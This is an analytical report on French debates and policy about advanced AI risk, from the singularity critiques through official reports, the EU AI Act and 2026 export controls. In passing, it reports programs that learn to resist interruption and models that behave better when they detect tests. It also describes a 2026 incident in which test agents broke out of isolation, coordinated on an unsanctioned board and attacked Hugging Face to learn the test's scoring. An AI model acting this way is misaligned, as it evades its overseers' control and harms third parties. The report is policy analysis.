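Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist and philosopher in Paris, challenged predictions of a "technological singularity" in *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017). The singularity is the moment at which machines would overtake human intelligence and begin to improve themselves beyond human control. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil had popularised the idea and put the date at around 2045.

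Ganascia argues that the forecast rests on a bad extrapolation. Kurzweil relied on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This is a past trend in one industry, and physical limits can end it. Faster chips would not guarantee intelligence in any case. Ganascia also accuses the forecasters of treating what is conceivable as probable, and then as inevitable. The publisher of his book describes the singularity as a new millenarianism, a secular version of the belief that the present world is about to end. In a review, *The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution reviewed by the preachers*, the neurobiologist Ben-Ari (2017) found the parallel with monotheistic religion "striking".

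Ganascia was suspicious of the technology companies too. He compared their leaders to firefighters who start fires, because they warned the public about a danger while building it. He thought the warnings distracted people from the companies' growing power. This suspicion has lasted. In an interview for Visionary Marketing's *AGI (General Artificial Intelligence), Myth or Reality?* (2024), he distinguished the singularity from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's, and the interviewer concluded that people had more to fear from other people than from AI. An essay in La Vie des idées (2025), published on the second day of the Paris summit, linked talk of machine "intelligence" and "learning" to transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology, and called transhumanism the main ideology of Silicon Valley.

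These are good arguments against Kurzweil's timetable, but they are much weaker against the idea of catastrophic AI risk. A terrorist could use a model to cause a catastrophe without a singularity, and a misaligned model could evade its operators without being conscious or improving itself without limit. Companies may well gain from frightening the public, but that doesn't show whether the danger exists.

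The philosopher Daniel Andler argued in his book *Intelligence artificielle, intelligence humaine* that AI systems solve problems, whereas human intelligence consists in dealing well with whole situations, in which it is often unclear what the problem is. *IA, quo vadis ?* (Andler and Khamassi, 2026) distinguishes two aims that researchers have had since the 1950s. One was to make a synthetic version of human intelligence, made of the same stuff, as synthetic vanilla has the same molecules as natural vanilla. The other was to make a substitute that does the same job but works differently inside, and that may do better than people at some tasks, such as chess. Early on, researchers set aside consciousness, understanding and emotion, and so in effect gave up the first aim.

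Andler and his co-author, the cognitive scientist Mehdi Khamassi, point out that there is no agreed definition of intelligence, so nobody can say which human tasks machines will never be able to do. This counts equally against confident predictions of AGI and confident denials of it. They also think that AGI would need some autonomy, meaning the ability to set its own goals and organise its actions to reach them, and they ask how to assess the risks. Their discussion is much closer to the concern about loss of control than Ganascia's book is. A substitute for intelligence would be enough to cause a loss of control, as long as it was good at reaching its goals.

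### Robots and algorithms in the press

In *Robots vs algorithmes* (2022), the sociologists Maxime Crépel and Dominique Cardon, of Sciences Po in Paris, measured criticism of AI in the press. They collected 29,342 articles on AI and algorithms from 47 general news sources in the United States and Britain between 2015 and 2019. They labelled 2,000 headlines by hand and used them to train a program to find articles that criticised the technology. It found 2,091, or about 7%.

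They then extracted 2,991 terms from these articles and mapped which ones appeared in the same sentences. The terms fell into 23 clusters. The largest, with 22% of the critical articles, was about the algorithms of websites such as Facebook and YouTube. The second, with 18%, was about the future of AI, including human extinction. Job losses followed with 14%, killer robots with 11% and facial recognition with 10%. When Crépel and Cardon divided the map in two, they found two quite different ways of writing.

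| | Robots | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of critical articles | 53% | 47% |
| Cause of the harm | Autonomous machines, such as drones or a future general AI | Parts of everyday services, such as news feeds and search engines |
| Victims | Humanity in general, and some occupations | Particular groups, such as children, women or black patients |
| Typical harms | Destruction, domination, replacement | Discrimination, surveillance, censorship |
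| Typical time | The next few decades, this century | This week, recent months |

Crépel and Cardon call the writing about robots "prophecy" and the writing about algorithms "critique". Critics identify a company, a victim and a rule that someone could enforce, while prophets warn of a threat to everybody at an uncertain date. It is hard to hold anyone responsible for such a threat, so prophecy largely stays outside politics. By this measure, the French state had been on the side of critique since 1978. The case of a mother who loses her housing benefit falls under critique, and the CNIL knows how to handle it.

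The study covers English-language newspapers, so it cannot show what French readers or officials thought. Crépel and Cardon also say that their sample is not representative. More importantly, the way journalists write about dangers is not evidence of which ones are real. The researchers did go beyond describing press coverage when they said that deep learning, the technique behind current AI, had little to do with the old dream of an autonomous machine. Developers have since used deep learning to build agents that carry out long tasks on their own. A danger can also move out of the left-hand column. Loss of control gained a responsible party and a date in 2026, when several governments asked named companies to test named models for it.

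### Who had the state's ear?

French thinkers about catastrophe had ties to the state. According to the catalogue entry for *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (Dupuy, 2004), Dupuy presented a first version of his theory on 1 March 2001 at a seminar on risk that the state planning office organised with the environment and economy ministries. According to a biographical note in *Principe de précaution et de catastrophisme éclairé* (Dupuy, 2003), he also sat on the Conseil général des Mines, a body of senior state engineers, and on the ethics and precaution committee of the national agricultural research institute. Stiegler joined the government's advisory council on digital technology in 2013.

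The state has also acted on fears about a new technology. Since 2013, companies that make, import or distribute nanoparticles in France have had to declare them every year, mainly because of concern about their effects on health. France has no comparable register for powerful AI models. Toxicology probably explains this difference better than philosophy does, since nanoparticles fitted into existing rules on chemicals and workplaces.

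Among philosophers of AI, the sceptic Ganascia held the most relevant official post. He chaired the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's largest public research organisation, when he published his book in 2017. That year, the government asked Cédric Villani to prepare a national AI strategy.

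## What did France's official reports say about advanced AI?

Between March 2017 and November 2024, French politicians and government advisers published four major reports on AI. Most of them recommended that the country invest more in AI and worry less about it. OPECST, parliament's office for assessing science and technology, produced the first and the last. Cédric Villani wrote the second at the prime minister's request, and a government-appointed commission wrote the third. OPECST treated loss of control as a real engineering problem in 2017, but Villani wrote little about it a year later, and his report shaped the national strategy.

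### A fantasy and a red button

On 29 February 2016, the Senate's economic affairs committee asked OPECST for a study of AI. The deputy Claude de Ganay and the senator Dominique Gillot had little more than six months to research it. They thought the public debate had started badly, with an open letter about the dangers of AI that 700 researchers and entrepreneurs signed in January 2015. In *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée*, de Ganay and Gillot (2017) wrote that no serious argument supported the letter's warning, and that the warning had fed irrational fears.

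De Ganay and Gillot made fifteen proposals for an AI that would be "controlled, useful and demystified". They said Parliament should avoid heavy legal constraints on research, and France should help to build European champions modelled on Airbus, train more specialists, bring more women into the field and set up a national institute for the ethics of AI. The last proposal was to watch for alarmist portrayals of AI, partly by encouraging journalism schools to teach a more balanced view. The two members did not cost their plan, but they quoted an estimate by Bertrand Braunschweig, a research director at Inria, of about €100 million a year for ten years from public and private sources. According to the two members' short summary, OPECST adopted the report unanimously.

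They called the arrival of superintelligence in the short or medium term a *fantasme*, a fantasy, and considered the long-term threat uncertain, but wrote that it made no sense to deny that such a machine was possible. They had met Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong, two Oxford researchers who took the danger seriously, but found French computer scientists and philosophers more persuasive. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, could not tell a cat from a dog. They were also drawn to the American philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Searle concluded that a machine could likewise appear to understand without understanding anything.

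Neither point is strong evidence about whether advanced AI is dangerous. The person in Searle's room still gives the right answers without understanding Chinese. De Ganay and Gillot made a stronger point when they wrote that nobody could prove scientifically when superintelligence would arrive. But that also weakens their own forecast that it would not arrive in the medium term.

De Ganay and Gillot discussed loss of control in a different chapter, on safety and robustness, where they called for more research. They described three French specialists' study of a military crisis in which AI systems drift into dangerous behaviour without any will to harm or any understanding of what they are doing. Each part of the system might be safe by itself, but the combination would be dangerous. One of the specialists, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, published his book against the singularity the same year, and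 evidently saw no contradiction between dismissing a machine takeover and worrying about machines that go wrong.

The two members also noted research at Google on programs that might learn to prevent people from interrupting them. They recommended "red buttons", real or virtual, for shutting systems down, and logs to help investigators trace failures. They admitted that a sudden shutdown could itself be dangerous, for example if the system ran a city's electricity supply. The roboticist Raja Chatila told them that by the time anyone pressed the button it would be too late, and that operators should watch constantly for early signs of deviation.

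This is close to what safety researchers were asking for in 2017. But de Ganay and Gillot rejected any broad use of the precautionary principle, because it would limit research in advance and make France lose its place in the international competition. They wanted engineers to solve the problem, but they did not want a law that made companies wait for the solution.

### Villani's plan for a "meaningful" AI

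Prime Minister Édouard Philippe gave Villani, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, six months from September 2017 to propose an AI strategy for France and Europe. Villani had a full-time team of seven and listed OPECST's report among his sources. *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (Villani, 2018) started from the premise that American and Chinese companies were so far ahead that France and Europe were already "cybercolonies" in many respects. Villani argued that the state had to give AI a purpose, or foreign companies would choose one.

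Villani's economic policy centred on data, which machine learning needs in large amounts. A few very large companies held most of it. He wanted the state to treat data as a common good, encourage companies to pool theirs and act as the trusted third party between them. In some cases the authorities could force a company to open up data of public interest. People could also retrieve their personal data, as was their right, and pass it on to public bodies. He did not see the GDPR as an obstacle to any of this, and thought Europe should make its high standards an advantage.

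Villani advised the government to concentrate on health, the environment, transport, and defence and security. All four mattered to the public, needed the state's involvement and offered France some chance of an advantage. Each would have a shared platform with data, software and computing power, and companies could test products in "sandboxes" where the state temporarily relaxed some rules. Public bodies spent nearly €70 billion a year on purchases, and he wanted more of that money to go to European innovators.

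He devoted one part of the report to ecology. He warned that the world's need for data storage could exceed the available production of silicon by 2040. He proposed creating a public calculator to compare the environmental impact of digital products, supporting low-energy chips, and releasing public data on weather, farming and energy.

Villani expected AI to change most jobs but thought nobody could say how many would disappear. He proposed a permanent public laboratory that would forecast the effects and test new kinds of training on the workers most at risk. He wanted France to triple the number of people trained in AI within three years. His chapter on inclusion dealt mainly with women, who held 33% of jobs in the digital sector but only 12% once he excluded support and general roles. He argued that the field's products would reflect the absence of women among the people making them.

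He recommended a network of interdisciplinary research institutes, a supercomputer and at least double the starting salary for public researchers. The government took up these research proposals most readily. *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Cassard, 2019) connects the report's publication with the AI summit of 29 March 2018, where Macron presented the national strategy. France planned to spend €1.5 billion on AI by 2022, according to European Scientist's *Europe trapped in the artificial intelligence paradox*. The state then chose four institutes, in Paris, Grenoble, Toulouse and Nice, and installed a supercomputer outside Paris.

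### What Villani counted as harm

Villani set aside existential threats in half a sentence, calling them "purely speculative considerations" without arguing that they were unreal. He then turned to the debate about everyday algorithms that chose people's news, purchases and exercise routines. His report includes science fiction short stories by two writers he had invited, but its ethics chapter is about harm that was already happening.

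Most of that harm came from what he called the "black box". In older software, a programmer writes the rules, so a bank can say which rule led it to refuse a loan. A deep neural network learns from examples and may contain millions of parameters, too many for anyone to follow a decision through. If the examples reflect past discrimination, the network will repeat it, and the person it harms may never find out why. Villani wanted more research into explaining such systems and proposed a body of certified experts who could audit them for courts and regulators.

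The auditors could sometimes test a system without seeing its code. To check whether a recruitment site treated women fairly, for example, they could submit a very large number of invented CVs from men and women with the same careers and compare the results. Before using a system, developers would also have to carry out a "discrimination impact assessment" modelled on the privacy assessment in the GDPR.

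Villani also saw a gap in data-protection law, because an algorithm can harm a neighbourhood without using anyone's name, for example by sending more police patrols there. He therefore called for collective rights over data and for group lawsuits that could win compensation as well as stop the infringement.

One section of Villani's report is titled "How Do We Stay in Control?", but it is about predictive policing and weapons. His main example was COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white ones. Villani worried that a judge would find it easier to follow the score than to read the file and defend a different decision. The CNIL had expressed the same fear in 2017. Villani considered technical means of aborting a machine's mission,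 and the danger that people would turn civilian AI into weapons, only in the pages on autonomous weapons.

The methods Villani proposed would also have been useful against the larger dangers. Evaluators send a frontier model thousands of requests to see whether it will help with a weapon, much as auditors send invented CVs to a recruitment site. Unlike a recruitment site, though, some frontier models can detect that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Still, if France had built Villani's corps of auditors in 2018, it would have had people with relevant skills when the governments at Bletchley called for safety tests five years later.

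### The AI Commission's case against alarm

Élisabeth Borne, then prime minister, announced the AI Commission in September 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. Its aim was to put France "at the forefront of the AI revolution", according to *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*, a notice from CASD, a French centre that gives researchers secure access to data. The economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure, led the Commission and gave Macron its 25 proposals on 13 March 2024.

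The Commission asked for €5 billion of public money a year for five years, or 0.3% of public spending by its estimate. This was far more than the 2018 strategy had provided. The Commission also wanted a €10 billion investment fund, large computing centres in France, training for the whole population and fewer prior authorisations for access to health data. It estimated that AI could raise annual GDP by €250 billion to €420 billion after ten years.

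The French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024) has a chapter called "Should we be afraid of AI?", which begins its answer with "No". The Commission argued that people have feared every major technology. Some feared that the speed of trains would blind passengers, which was false, and others feared accidents, which did happen but which the authorities learned to manage. The Commission considered the real risks of AI similarly manageable. It thought AI would not permanently favour cybercriminals over defenders, provided the defenders used it too, and that generative AI made biological and chemical weapons no easier to produce than an online search did. It also argued that no AI yet surpassed people in all tasks, "let alone" threatened humanity, and that such prospects were "still hypothetical" and could not be "the alpha and omega" of policy.

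The French Artificial Intelligence Commission also accepted that these prospects called for vigilance, and said it was essential for France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems and anticipate new risks. Its diagram of risks includes "critical emergent behavior" and "systemic accident", though the chapter doesn't explain either. This was a considerable change from Villani's half-sentence, and it came almost a year before the launch of INESIA.

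Critics thought the Commission had barely looked at the warnings it rejected. *Counter Expertise to the AI Commission Report* accuses it of confusing two documents, and a footnote in the Commission's report confirms this. The Commission described a May 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But the footnote cites the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked for a pause in AI development. The mistake suggests that nobody at the Commission had studied the opposing case closely, though it doesn't make the Commission's argument wrong.

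The boldest proposal was a World AI Organization. A coalition of "like-minded countries" would found it, and governments, companies, researchers, trade unions and citizens would run it together. It would share research on how AI systems work and affect society, and set binding standards for the systems and for auditing them. The Commission also suggested an international fund of €500 million a year for public-interest AI, and asked everyone who invested in computing power to offer 1% of it to developing countries.

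Binding standards with audits would be a stronger safeguard than anything governments had agreed at Bletchley. The membership is a weakness, because the leading developers were in the United States and China, and an organisation without either country could not bind them all. A wider membership would have made it harder to agree on standards. The Commission also gave governments little reason to accept such a strong body, since it had just told them that the gravest dangers were hypothetical.

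### How the argument looks in late 2026

The Commission's narrowest claim has held up, because people still do better than any AI at many tasks, but the gap is closing quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the test and reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The Commission had predicted that if AI did surpass people, it would do so gradually, which may still be true.

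The claim about cybercrime looks weaker. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The median cost for the newer model was $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test therefore shows how cheap a skilled attack has become, but not whether defenders with equally good tools could stop it, which was the Commission's condition.

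On biological weapons, the Commission relied on a study by the American research institute RAND, in which teams playing attackers planned attacks with and without a language model's help. The study was reasonable evidence about the models of 2023. By May 2025, Anthropic had put stricter safeguards on its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training with such weapons. This was a precaution, not proof that the model could do so, but it meant that Anthropic was no longer willing to offer the reassurance the Commission had given fourteen months earlier.

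People can also lose control of AI that is not better than them at everything. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. The attack did not threaten human extinction, but it resembles the crisis that de Ganay and Gillot described in 2017, in which systems without harmful goals become dangerous in combination.

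The Commission's argument had a basic flaw even in 2024. It judged the benefits of AI by where the technology might be in 2034, but the gravest dangers mainly by what "today's AI" could do. It called for spending €25 billion based on uncertain growth forecasts, yet took the uncertainty of disaster forecasts as a reason to stay calm. Had it used the same ten-year horizon for both, it could still have asked for the money, but it would also have had to say how much France should spend on preparing for the worst case.

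### The second OPECST report and the auditors

Aghion and Bouverot discussed their conclusions with OPECST on 26 March 2024, in a hearing recorded in *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024). OPECST was already working on a follow-up study. The governing bodies of both houses of parliament had jointly requested it, a rare procedure that marked the office's fortieth anniversary. The deputy Sabatou and the senators Chaize and Narassiguin presented the study in November. They explained how generative models work, compared France's strategy with those of almost twenty other countries and examined about ten plans for governing AI worldwide. Five of their 18 recommendations were for the coming Paris summit.

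The tone had not changed much since 2017. De Ganay and Gillot had opened their report with Marie Curie's saying that nothing in life is to be feared and everything is to be understood. It came up again at the meeting where OPECST examined the new report. The advice suits a technology that somebody understands, but the governments at Bletchley had not described frontier models that way.

In November 2025, the national audit office reviewed what the strategy had achieved, dividing it into three phases (Cour des comptes, 2025). The first, from 2018 to 2022, strengthened research. The second, which the government announced in late 2021 and mostly carried out from 2023, aimed to spread AI through the economy. Macron announced the third at the Paris summit. The auditors found that the first phase had launched a real public policy on AI but had covered only part of what Villani had identified. They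 were more critical than the government's own advisers, but they judged that phase against Villani's recommendations, which a government could carry out in full without preparing for a catastrophe.

| Report | Who asked for it | Main proposals and money | On extreme risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Ganay and Gillot, March 2017 | Senate economic affairs committee | 15 proposals, including light regulation and an ethics institute; quoted an estimate of €100 million a year | Imminent superintelligence a "fantasy"; loss of control a subject for research, with "red buttons" |
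| Villani, March 2018 | Prime Minister Philippe | Shared data, four priority sectors, research institutes, audits; €1.5 billion planned by 2022 for the strategy that followed | Existential threats "purely speculative" |
| French Artificial Intelligence Commission, March 2024 | Prime Minister Borne | 25 proposals, including a World AI Organization; asked for €5 billion a year for five years and a €10 billion fund | "Still hypothetical", but a reason for vigilance and for testing advanced models |
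| Sabatou and colleagues, November 2024 | Governing bodies of both houses of parliament | 18 recommendations, five of them for the Paris summit | Discussed at a meeting that recalled Curie's "nothing is to be feared" |

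## How did the pursuit of sovereignty shape France's position on AI regulation?

In French AI policy, sovereignty means being able to build, run and evaluate AI without depending on foreign states or companies. The French government resisted binding EU obligations for developers of large models in 2023 to protect this independence. In 2026, after the US government had cut off foreign access to two American models, Macron helped launch a European research laboratory for the same reason. French governments had reacted to dependence on American technology in much the same way in the 1960s.

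### From nuclear weapons to computers

Charles de Gaulle, president from 1959 to 1969, thought that no country could leave its survival to an ally. He believed that an American president might not risk New York to save Paris, so France needed nuclear weapons that it could build and fire alone. France tested its first bomb in 1960, and de Gaulle took the country out of NATO's integrated military command in 1966.

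France needed powerful computers to design a hydrogen bomb, but in the mid-1960s the American government refused to license the export of a Control Data machine for the French weapons programme. The American company General Electric had also taken control of Bull, the leading French computer manufacturer, in 1964. De Gaulle's government responded in July 1966 with the Plan Calcul, a programme to create a French computer industry. The state subsidised a new manufacturer, the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique (CII), steered public orders towards it, and founded the research institute that is now Inria.

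CII never came close to matching IBM, the American market leader. In 1975, the government pulled it out of a European joint venture with Siemens and Philips and merged it with a company that the American group Honeywell partly owned. Inria survived, so the Plan Calcul was much more successful at producing experts than a national champion.

In January 1978, two senior finance officials, Simon Nora and Alain Minc, delivered the report *L'informatisation de la société* to President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing. They worried more about who would control the networks and the information than about who made the machines. They argued that if French people relied on American databases, foreigners would organise the country's collective memory, so building French databases was a matter of sovereignty. They wanted the state to develop telecommunications combined with computing, which they called *télématique*.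 The state soon put Minitel terminals into millions of homes, giving people access to online services over the telephone line. Minitel was successful for years before the internet replaced it.

The law on computing and liberties, which dates from the same month, protected citizens from the state's computers. Nora and Minc were more concerned with foreign companies, from which they wanted to protect the state. Neither the law nor their report had much to do with the risk of operators losing control of a machine.

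### What does sovereignty mean for AI?

French politicians use the word for at least four things, and a policy that serves one of them may do little for the others.

Owning computing capacity is the most expensive part of pursuing sovereignty. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the EU was offering €10 billion for seven data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, and hoped to attract another €20 billion from private investors. France planned to contribute €100 million, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that public bodies had committed only about €1 billion when bidding opened in July, and that the chips would still be American. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories*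 (2026) questioned whether a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model" was a safe way to pursue independence. A data centre near Paris makes it harder for a foreign cloud company to cut off a French hospital, but it needs new chips every few years, and the US government can restrict their supply.

A second aim is to have French companies that make models, which in practice means Mistral AI. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded it in April 2023 after working for Google DeepMind and Meta. McNeil described Mistral's data centre in Paris as one of the largest for AI in the EU. The company has grown quickly, but Fortune (2026) wrote in June that it still trailed its American rivals on frontier models. Much of its early money came from American investors, and the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, became its largest shareholder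 in 2025.

Open-weight models offer a cheaper kind of independence. Once a ministry has downloaded a model's parameters and runs them on its own computers, nobody abroad can switch the model off, even if it came from a foreign developer such as China's DeepSeek. For the same reason, developers cannot recall a model that turns out to be dangerous, so the person who asked for a nerve agent in the CNIL example would also keep a working copy.

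Independent expertise means having people who can test a model and tell a minister whether a company's assurances are true. The government created INESIA partly for this purpose. Developing this expertise costs far less than building a national champion, but testers still need computers and access to the models.

### The dispute over the EU AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, regulated AI by its use. A company that sold recruitment software would have strict duties, but the developer of a general-purpose model would have almost none. In May 2022, France circulated a draft that also gave some duties to providers of general-purpose AI. It was then chairing the EU Council, which brings together the member states' governments. The draft suggests that French officials did not yet see such duties as a threat to the country's industry, which did not yet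 include Mistral. The French government may not have wanted the duties, though, because a country in the chair looks for a text that others can accept.

OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In June 2023, the European Parliament demanded much more from the developers of what it called foundation models, meaning large models that other companies can adapt to many tasks. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. They would also have to test their models with the help of independent experts, keep technical documents for regulators and register the models in an EU database. Later that month, more than 150 executives of European companies argued in an open letter that the draft would harm Europe's competitiveness.

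One of the letter's organisers was Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until May 2022 and was now a Mistral adviser and shareholder. The French ethics authority had barred him for three years from lobbying ministers he had served with, and he said he had complied. He and Mensch both sat on the government's AI Commission, which was preparing its report at the time. This gave them an official channel for views in which they had a commercial interest.

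By October, the negotiators were close to a compromise that would have put the heaviest duties on the most powerful models. The French, German and Italian governments rejected it at a meeting of officials on 10 November. A week later, they circulated a joint paper that proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish a model card, a document that describes what a model can do, how the developer tested it and where it fails. A European body could check the cards, but the governments would consider penalties only after repeated breaches.

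The three governments argued that the risk came from how people used AI rather than from the technology itself, and they did not want to write untested standards into law. Their concern about standards had some merit, because in 2023 evaluators had no agreed way to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Their argument about use fits the case of the mother who loses her housing benefit, where the benefits office decides how to use the program, but it fits a misaligned model poorly. Misalignment arises in training, which only the developer can examine, and it reaches every company that builds on the model.

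France became much more hostile to the Act's duties once it had a company, Mistral, to protect. GZERO Media, a news site on international politics, described the French campaign as an attempt to "water down" the Act to help companies like Mistral. Germany had a similar company, Aleph Alpha, which also objected to the duties. Lobbying probably doesn't fully explain France's position, because the government had wanted national champions since the Plan Calcul and needed little persuading.

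### The December compromise and the Microsoft deal

Negotiators agreed on the Act late on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. It would impose binding duties, light for all general-purpose models and heavier for those with "systemic risk". Macron complained three days later that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. French officials kept pressing for changes until 2 February 2024, when the ambassadors of all the member states approved the text. The Act came into force that August.

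France got more from the compromise than its complaints suggested. The law left the details to a code of practice, the kind of instrument the three governments had wanted, but backed it with legal force. Open-weight models were exempt from most of the documentation duties unless they posed a systemic risk, and the threshold for that category was far above anything Mistral had released.

On 26 February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership in which Microsoft would offer Mistral's models to its cloud customers and invest €15 million in the company. The same day, Mistral released Mistral Large, its most capable model at the time, without publishing the weights. Some members of the European Parliament were furious, because they had heard for months that lighter rules would protect an independent, open European alternative to the large American companies.

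The deal undermined the argument for the exemption. The government had treated Mistral's commercial interests as if they were France's independence, and within three months the company chose to reach its customers through an American cloud. The deal did not give Microsoft control, since Mistral had raised €385 million in December, about 25 times what Microsoft was investing. A young company also has good reasons to sell through the largest distributors.

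### How the 10^25 threshold works

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities that create systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. An operation is a single calculation, such as one addition or one multiplication. For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, often short words or parts of words. For each token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

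A model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) trained on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10^13) therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Training it on two trillion more tokens would put it above the threshold but hardly make it more dangerous. Llama 3.1, which Meta released with open weights in July 2024, was well above the threshold.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above the line? |
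|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | No |
| Same model with more text | 100 billion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |

On the day of the December agreement, Mistral released a new model, Mixtral, for anyone to download. Mixtral uses only about 13 billion of its parameters for each token, so by the formula it would have needed almost 130 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, far more than any developer was using. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was probably above it. In effect, the compromise applied the safety duties to the leading American developers but not to Mistral. Mistral did not stay below the threshold for long. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train.

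Lawmakers chose training compute because developers can estimate it before training starts, whereas they can't know a model's capabilities until they test it. Compute is a rough proxy for capabilities because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same number of operations. A dangerous model may one day fall below the threshold, while models that have become ordinary stay above it. The Act therefore allows the Commission to change the threshold, and to designate a model below it as posing systemic risk if it has similar capabilities or reach to those above. The developer of a model above the threshold can try to show that it poses no such risk.

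All providers of general-purpose models have to document how they built them, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-weight models. Above the line, they must also:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the authorities;
- protect the model and its computers against theft and attack.

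The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The examples of systemic risk in the Act's preamble include help with chemical and biological weapons, failures of human control and models that copy themselves. France had resisted these duties, but since August 2024 EU law has treated loss of control as a risk that companies have to manage.

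### Who signed the code of practice?

Independent experts wrote the code for the Commission, which published it on 10 July 2025. Following it is voluntary but gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It singles out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A company that signs must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, test the model before release and send the results to the EU's AI Office. In many cases it must also let outside evaluators test the model.

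Mistral was one of the first companies to say it would sign the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon also signed. Elon Musk's company xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused the whole code, saying it went beyond the law. A week before the code appeared, however, Mensch had joined the heads of dozens of European companies in asking the EU to suspend the Act's main duties for two years. Mistral still had reason to sign, because it had to comply somehow once the duties were law, and the code was probably the least burdensome way to do so. Signing may also have helped with customers such as banks and armies, which care whether a supplier's models are reliable.

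The French government also wanted a delay. At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025, France and Germany called for the EU to postpone its rules on high-risk uses by a year. The next day, the Commission proposed a longer delay, and negotiators from the Parliament and the member states agreed on the new dates in May 2026. The duties for uses such as recruitment and deciding who receives benefits moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into products moved to August 2028.

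The duties for frontier models stayed on schedule, and the Commission can already enforce the systemic-risk rules that France had opposed. A mother applying for housing benefit has to wait longer for the AI Act's protection, though the GDPR still covers her. This is the opposite of what French policy since 1978 would suggest.

### Washington withdraws two models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released days before. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national, even an employee, access to the models. The government had never before applied export controls to AI models in this way.

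The US government was worried about jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model ignores its safety rules. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that rival models had them too, according to the German broadcaster DW. The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company suspended access for everyone.

The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was among those who lost access to Anthropic's models, and that the Commission had to negotiate with the White House rather than with the company. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The interruption lasted less than three weeks.

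French politicians saw the export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models as proof of dependence on American AI. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) noted that both Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Macron's party, and Jordan Bardella of the far-right National Rally joined the calls for AI sovereignty. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, wrote that the order confirmed European fears of an American "kill switch". Fortune quoted Marc Warner, head of the AI company Faculty, as saying that "almost nobody took seriously" the possibility of such a cut-off before the order.

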